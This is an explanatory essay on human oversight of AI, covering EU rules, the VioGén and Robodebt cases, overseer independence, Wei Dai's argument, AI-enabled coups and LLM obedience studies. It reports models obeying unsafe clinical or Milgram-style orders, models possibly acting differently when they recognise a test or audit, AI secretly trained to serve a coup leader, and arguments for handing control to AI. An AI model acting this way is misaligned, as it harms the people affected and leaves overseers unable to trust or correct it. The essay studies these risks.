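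A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so companies still have no official standard for what counts as effective oversight.

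### Knowledge and freedom to act

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, gives a more detailed list of conditions. Three are for monitoring a system, which depends mainly on knowledge, and two are for intervening, which depends mainly on freedom to act.

| Condition | What it means for an overseer | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
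| Information availability | She has the right information in time | Knowledge |
| Information detection | She notices the warning signs | Knowledge |
| Information interpretation | She judges correctly how serious they are | Knowledge |
| Oversight capability | She has the authority, skill and willingness to act | Freedom to act, and some knowledge |
| Intervention feasibility | A suitable action exists, at a bearable cost | Freedom to act |

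Situational pressure most directly affects the last two conditions. An overseer may avoid pressing a stop button because an hour's downtime would lose the company a contract. Pressure can also affect what she knows. According to the framework, productivity targets may reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and what people expect to lose by intervening influences how they interpret a warning. Someone who would lose a lot by stopping the system has a reason not to find anything wrong with it.

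The paper proposing the framework applies it in theory to four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, but does not measure whether meeting the conditions reduces harm. It also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. The organisation can then blame the human overseer for failures she had no power to prevent.

Formal authority can be almost worthless to an overseer who lacks time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with a background in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They also said they wanted a clear role and a chance to discuss cases with other overseers. These were small workshops about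 designing better software, so they show what overseers want but not what makes them catch errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue more generally that human review can be review in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

### Risk scores in Spanish police stations

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk of another attack. An officer enters the answers to a questionnaire, and the program calculates a risk level that determines how much protection she receives. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on her discreetly. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* says officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater, but it cites a 2014 study that found they kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases.

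Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, published *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) after the Spanish ministry did not take up its offers of a free internal audit. Its summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, gives the same figure of 95 per cent and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm. If the figure comes from the 2014 study, it is weak evidence of how officers use the program now.

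Even a current figure would not show whether officers were checking the scores properly. If the program scored 1,000 cases and 50 of the scores were too low, an officer who raised exactly those 50 would agree with the program 95 per cent of the time. An officer who raised 50 scores at random would agree just as often, but would correct only two or three of the errors on average. If 200 scores were too low, an officer who correctly raised 50 of them would also agree 95 per cent of the time, but would miss 150 women in danger.

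The outcomes for the women are also hard to interpret. If a woman with a high score is not attacked, the score may have been wrong, or the police may have protected her. A better test would be to give officers past cases that experts had assessed, with some of the scores altered, and count how many of those the officers corrected. Officers could also record their own assessment before seeing the program's, which would show how often they changed their minds to match it.

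The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes Lobna Hemid, whom the program rated low risk. The police accepted the score and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. One case cannot show how often officers should overrule the program. The article also reports that the program has reduced repeat attacks overall, so overruling it more often would not necessarily protect more women. Women could catch some errors themselves if they knew their scores, but only 35 per cent do, according to Eticas.

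### Staff who objected to Robodebt

The Spanish officers may have agreed with the scores, but in Australia's Robodebt scheme, some staff recognised that an automated system was making mistakes and objected. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used yearly tax records to check whether people had been overpaid welfare. It spread each person's income evenly over the year, even if they had worked for only part of it.

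Suppose a woman received benefits for six months while she had no work, then earned A$26,000 in the other six months. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She therefore seems to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while she was on benefits, although she reported everything correctly.

A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the errors with her managers and wrote to the head of her department, but the scheme continued.

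Taylor had noticed the problem and was willing to speak up, but she had no authority to stop the debt notices, so choosing staff with a stronger conscience would not have solved the problem. The inquiry cannot show how common her conduct was, because people who noticed the errors and kept quiet left little evidence. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI, but an overseer without the power to stop a system faces the same difficulty with either.

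### Five overseers and one wrongful order

An organisation might try to protect itself by appointing more overseers. Suppose that a manager orders five of them to approve something they ought to refuse, and that each would comply with a probability of 0.65, close to the rate in Milgram's baseline version. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is:

0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12

Now suppose that one shared pressure, such as a threat to close the department, makes all five overseers comply in 65 per cent of cases, and that they all refuse in the rest. Four of the overseers then add no safety, because a single overseer would also comply in 65 per cent of cases. If the shared pressure determines all five decisions in half of the cases and the overseers decide independently in the other half, all five comply in about 38 per cent of cases.

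The number of refusals needed to stop the order also matters. The table gives the chance that the five overseers would stop it.

| Refusals needed | Independent decisions | One shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | 35% |
| Two | 57% | 35% |
| Three | 24% | 35% |

In this example, a single overseer would stop the order 35 per cent of the time. Five independent overseers who decide by majority would stop it less often, because each is more likely to comply than to object. Letting any one of them stop the system works much better but causes more false alarms. If each overseer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound decisions, five independent overseers will block about 23 per cent of them.

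Real overseers are unlikely to be fully independent, since they often have the same manager, training and deadlines. Each may also feel less responsible because the others are there. When the Dagstuhl group applied its framework to hiring, it found this risk with just two overseers. If having four colleagues raised each person's chance of complying from 65 to 92 per cent, all five would comply about 66 per cent of the time even without a shared pressure, and the group would be no safer than one person. Researchers have not measured these probabilities for people who oversee AI, so the example only illustrates how much the benefit of adding overseers depends on their independence.

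For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Either person can therefore block the action. If each overseer independently had the same 0.65 probability of complying with a wrongful order, both would comply 42 per cent of the time. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

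### Arrangements that make refusal easier

The first arrangement that the evidence favours is having a colleague who can refuse before others do. Researchers have tested this with obedience to a human authority, but its value for people who oversee AI is inferred. Two defiant peers had a large effect in Milgram's laboratory, but a single dissenter in Burger's study did not. If one refusal is enough to stop a system, the first person to refuse does not need to influence anyone else. Their example matters more when several people must refuse, or when a manager can overrule the first refusal.

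Refusing can also be harder when colleagues have already approved. Overseers could avoid this by recording their decisions before they see anyone else's. Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted the group more when they wrote their answers down first, but applying this result to overseers is again an inference.

Overseers might find it easier to stop a system if they didn't have to confront a superior, though this is an inference even when the authority is human. Obedience was much lower in the versions of Milgram's experiment in which people could stop without a clash, but those versions also differed in other ways. An overseer could have a button that pauses the system and alerts a safety team outside her department. Alternatively, the system could halt unless she approves the next step. EDPS (2026), a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions,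 also calls for more fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high.

A procedure that lets an overseer withdraw discreetly from a case must also stop the harm. Many of the policemen who avoided shooting at Józefów did so quietly, but the killing continued without them. If an overseer can only hand a troubling case to a colleague, the organisation may keep passing it on until somebody approves it.

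The recommendation to protect operators from reprisal is also an inference. The regulator's earlier brief, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), recommends that operators be able to act without fear of repercussions, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025). This is sensible where someone could lose her job for refusing, but it may not be enough, since most people in the baseline version of Milgram's experiment obeyed with no job at risk.

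The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) already gives some protection to people who report wrongdoing. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Employers may not dismiss, demote or harass someone for reporting, and if they take action against her, they must prove that it had another cause. She is protected even if she was wrong, provided she had reasonable grounds for her belief. She can also report directly to the authorities instead of her employer. However, the directive excludes some national security matters, and several countries have implemented it imperfectly.

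The directive protects people who report a breach of the law, but not every overseer who stops a system because she is worried about it. The oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an employer who ignores an overseer's objection may not be breaching those duties, and she may have to rely on another law, such as data protection or product safety, for her report to be protected.

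## The dispute over how far AI safety can rest on human judgement

The European Union's oversight rules are based on the assumption that a competent person with enough authority and support will usually make good decisions about an AI system. Some people who work on AI safety doubt this, partly because employers can pressure overseers, but also because they think human values themselves may be unreliable in the situations that advanced AI could create.

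### Wei Dai's argument

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai started from two known weaknesses of machine learning. A system trained on examples may fail on inputs unlike them, a problem called distributional shift. It may also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to cause errors. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems. People form their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range their moral reactions may be close to random.

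If he is right, faithfully serving its operators does not make an AI safe. It could give them new powers faster than they can learn to use them well. While looking for what they like best, it could stumble on things that exploit their weaknesses, or moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. People who are unsure of their values would be especially vulnerable because they want to hear new arguments, whereas a fanatic can tell his AI to block them.

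Dai gave the example of someone who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it wrong to shut the game down? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never plans to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies? Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it may be wasting resources that could do more good elsewhere. Few people would trust their intuitions about such cases.

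### Replies to the argument

One critic thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people whose quick intuitions may go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations can also reason explicitly and recognise the limits of their understanding. Dai partly agreed, since people feel confused when their intuition and reasoning conflict. But he argued that both can be wrong in the same direction, or that people can be so confident in one that they ignore the other. He doubted that this safeguard would hold against a powerful AI, given that human persuaders alone had overcome it in cults and Nazism.

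Dai also thought that explicit reasoning may eventually reach the right answer, given friendly discussion, but can be wrong for a long time first. The critic largely agreed, but pointed out that it has worked well in conditions very different from those humans evolved in. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fail on pictures almost identical to ones they get right. This is a good reason to think people are less brittle than the classifiers Dai had in mind.

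A commenter called cousin_it took the opposite view, that instinct protects people from dangerous reasoning. If someone's grand theory requires killing a whole class of people, a gut feeling that this is wrong may stop them. Dai answered that gut feelings come from narrow experience too, as his example about the game was meant to show.

Other replies accept that people are unreliable and change whom the AI answers to. Dai himself suggested an AI whose ultimate goal refers to what people would conclude in a safe, familiar and supportive environment, which he imagined as home to detailed computer simulations of human brains. Since nobody can run these simulations, the AI would learn from real people in the meantime and discount what they said if their values became corrupted. One critic objected that people facing a situation may understand it better than people thinking about it from a distance,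 but accepted the reply that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought they needed. It remains unclear how an AI would work out what such people would decide without creating them.

A more practical hope is to train the people who supervise AI out of these weaknesses. That might work for a company's own staff, but another researcher noted that it would not help with the public. Once millions of people are using AI to get what they want, nobody can replace them with trained supervisors. He agreed that some situations make people behave badly, but thought getting AI to do what its users intend was a separate problem and a better use of his time.

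Carlsmith, a writer on AI alignment, points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use even though they remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. He argues that an AI needs near-perfect values only if it will pursue its own long-term goals with enormous power, and that an AI that only has to follow instructions safely can have more flaws. The argument might also apply to people, whose values could be good enough for supervising limited, reversible decisions even if nobody should trust them with the whole future.

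### What the experiments on pressure add

Dai's argument concerns people who face strange new options, whereas most social psychology experiments put people under social pressure. The moral question in Milgram's laboratory was familiar. Many participants knew that they should not hurt the learner, said so, and continued anyway. Dai fears instead that people will have no sound judgement to act on. The obedience experiments therefore support his conclusion that good conduct in ordinary life is a poor guide to conduct elsewhere, but they give little support to his explanation.

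Milgram's experiments and the shootings at Józefów weaken cousin_it's reply. Milgram's participants trembled and sweated, and some of the policemen at Józefów were sick, so they apparently had an instinct that what they were doing was wrong, but most of them carried on. An instinct that people can override on instruction is a weak safety check, though it may have influenced those who stopped.

The evidence on whether people notice trouble is mixed. In Milgram's experiments, many of those who refused did so when the learner first asked to be released. Fred Prozi, another participant, also noticed something was wrong, but he took his doubts to the experimenter, who reassured him. An overseer who is confused by an AI's work may likewise ask the AI to explain it. People also often notice nothing. Most of the programmers who missed hidden defects in an AI agent's code were confident that it met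 all the requirements.

The idea of relying on people in better conditions has the most experimental support. Milgram's participants were much less obedient when two colleagues refused or the experimenter left the room, although their character was no better. This supports protecting overseers from pressure, but it does not show that people free of pressure would know what to do about the creatures in the game. The experiments in which chatbots changed people's moral ratings are more relevant to Dai's worry, but they used familiar cases, such as a manager promoting a relative.

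Researchers could test Dai's argument more directly by asking people about cases further and further from everyday life. The results would support Dai if people contradicted themselves when asked again a week later, or changed their answers when the question was reworded, more often in the stranger cases. Even if people's answers were consistent, they could still be wrong.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, makes a general case for research on human judgement. Some methods of training AI depend on people's answers to questions about what they want or which argument is better. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful answer. The method works only if judges tend to favour the honest side, and whether they do is a question about human psychology.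 Irving and Askell proposed studying this with people in the roles of the AI systems, so that researchers would not have to wait for more capable machines. Such experiments could also test how pressure affects judges, for instance by telling some of them how their colleagues had voted.

### Human refusal as a check on power

An unreliable conscience can still be valuable if nothing else can replace it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who try to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. They need soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state or a company's leaders, or secretly trained to serve someone else.

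The historical cases suggest that this check is real but limited. At Józefów, some men refused, but the massacre went ahead because the others could carry it out. Refusal is more effective when the people who refuse are hard to replace, or when enough of them refuse at once. The expectation of refusal may also deter a leader from giving an order at all, and that effect would not show up in a count of who obeyed and who disobeyed. An AI workforce could remove the check even if most human soldiers would have obeyed, because a leader would no longer have to worry about the rest.

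Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules to that effect. But unlike thousands of soldiers, thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws. If one of those flaws makes the model comply, most of the copies will probably comply together, much like overseers who all face the same pressure. Whoever controls the training could also remove the refusals from every copy at once.

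This creates a difficulty for Carlsmith's aim of building AI that safely follows instructions. By "safely" he means, among other things, that the AI neither resists shutdown nor takes over the world. An AI could meet both conditions and still help its operator take over a country. Dai noted the same tension in 2018, writing that an AI's willingness to accept human correction is in some ways opposed to safety.

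### Whether language models would be steadier

If human judgement is unreliable, one alternative is to let AI make more of the decisions. Dai mentioned the possibility of transferring power from people who are probably unsafe to AIs designed from the start to be safe. Researchers can test whether current systems would resist pressure any better than people do, and several groups have put language models through versions of Milgram's and Asch's experiments.

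Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, gave eleven models the role of teacher. The shock machine had twelve buttons. A program supplied the experimenter's and learner's lines, and if a model refused, the experimenter insisted up to five times. The researchers ran each model 30 times in each of eight conditions.

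Kimi-K2.5 never pressed the last button and MiniMax-M2.5 pressed it in one run out of 240, while two other models pressed it in nearly every run. On average, the models pressed it in about 30 per cent of runs, less than half the rate in Milgram's baseline version, though the two procedures are too different for a close comparison. Models reached the end in 36 per cent of runs when the researchers deleted the models' earlier comments from the conversation, leaving only a record of the buttons pressed, and in 25 per cent when the comments remained. A threat to shut the model down made little difference. Pihlakas and Dagohoy did not test any of these differences for statistical significance.

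Some apparent obedience may have come from the software. Models had to begin each reply with a set word, and the program discarded replies in the wrong format and asked again. Some models often seem to have broken the format when they refused, so the program could discard a model's refusal and the model could then comply on the next attempt.

A team that included Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa found much more obedience. He says in Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* that AI agents based on ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi went to 450 volts in 79 per cent of 80 runs. Afterwards they rated the stronger shocks as less moral. However, when a model refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. It may then have imitated a typical participant in a famous experiment. If so, the result shows how well it could reproduce that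 participant's behaviour.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, a 2022 paper that simulated Milgram's study, added a new scenario because the model had probably read about the original. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this problem directly with Asch's line task. Five scripted participants gave a wrong answer before the model replied. Some prompts presented the exercise as an ordinary group task, and others explicitly as a replication of Asch's experiment.

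Without the label, all three models Bose tested ignored the group. With it, two Llama models still almost never conformed, but gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate rose from 0 to 83.3 per cent, more than twice the rate among Asch's students. It often stated the correct answer and then gave the group's. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, its rate with the label fell to 39.2 per cent. The model may have been reproducing the result described in its training data, or it may have treated the word "conformity" in the prompt as an instruction. Neither would be a response to the kind of social pressure Asch studied.

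More recent models do follow a group, but only in some circumstances. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fill a gap in a sentence. They recorded which words each model chose on its own, then told it that other participants had all picked a different word. The table shows how much more often the models chose the group's word when told that ten other participants had picked it.

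| The word the others chose | Average increase |
|---|---|
| One the model sometimes wrote itself | 49 percentage points |
| One it never wrote, with nearly the same meaning as its favourite | 30 |
| One it never wrote, with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
| One it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 |

Several words could fit each gap, so a model that follows the group may just be using other people's answers as evidence about which word fits best. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that someone could lead a model to a bad answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test such a series. The models almost never adopted a clearly wrong answer, either in their study or in Bose's tests without the label, whereas Asch's students did so more than a third of the time.

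Medical orders are closer to the decisions an overseer might face. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models cases with a choice between a safe action and an unsafe one, such as cancelling a patient's follow-up tests to reduce workload. The models chose the unsafe action in 14.3 per cent of cases without added pressure and 16.0 per cent when a superior gave the order. A short reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe lowered these figures to 8.3 and 9.6 per cent.

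Omar and colleagues conclude that the models are consistently obedient to authority, but authority raised the rate of unsafe choices by less than two percentage points. Most of those choices would have happened without it, so the models' main weakness seems to be accepting bad requests from anyone. In Emilie Caspar's experiment, by contrast, orders roughly doubled how often volunteers gave shocks, though her task was very different. The reminder helped most with cases based on real hospital records, where it cut unsafe choices from 46.6 to 24.5 per cent, which is still far too many for a hospital.

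These results show that AI judgement is easier to test repeatedly than human judgement, not that it is steadier in general. A model can start each session with no memory of the last, so researchers can measure how consistently it refuses, whereas nobody could put the same person through Milgram's experiment a hundred times. However, a model may recognise a test. Bose cites research in which models refused more often when they seemed to treat the situation as an audit. A model with a perfect record in such tests might therefore behave differently at work, just as an employee might behave differently on the job than in an interview.

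### The public dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. The argument was already under way when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills attributed this account to people familiar with internal discussions.

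According to Mills, supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer. The comparison works best for decisions that people make often and whose results they can measure in an agreed way, such as by counting crashes. People have no agreed measure for deciding how to share out a country's wealth.

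Rival executives rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common in AI safety circles to expect a handover, though not everyone who expected one thought it would be good.

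Mills also quoted a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that people would want AI to make the decisions when lives or safety were at stake. Amodei had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

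Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. In his view, the report had confused letting AI govern with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

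All these executives sell AI systems, so their statements are also advertising. As stated, though, Amodei's and Altman's positions are similar, since both want people to stay in control while AI does more of the work. Evidence of human weakness also does not refute Amodei's objection to AI government. If people have a right to govern themselves, they keep it even if they are easy to pressure, just as voters keep the right to vote after choosing badly.

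His distinction between governing and completing a task is harder to apply. Spain's VioGén program completes a task when it estimates a woman's risk, but if officers rarely change its score, it in effect also decides how much protection she receives.
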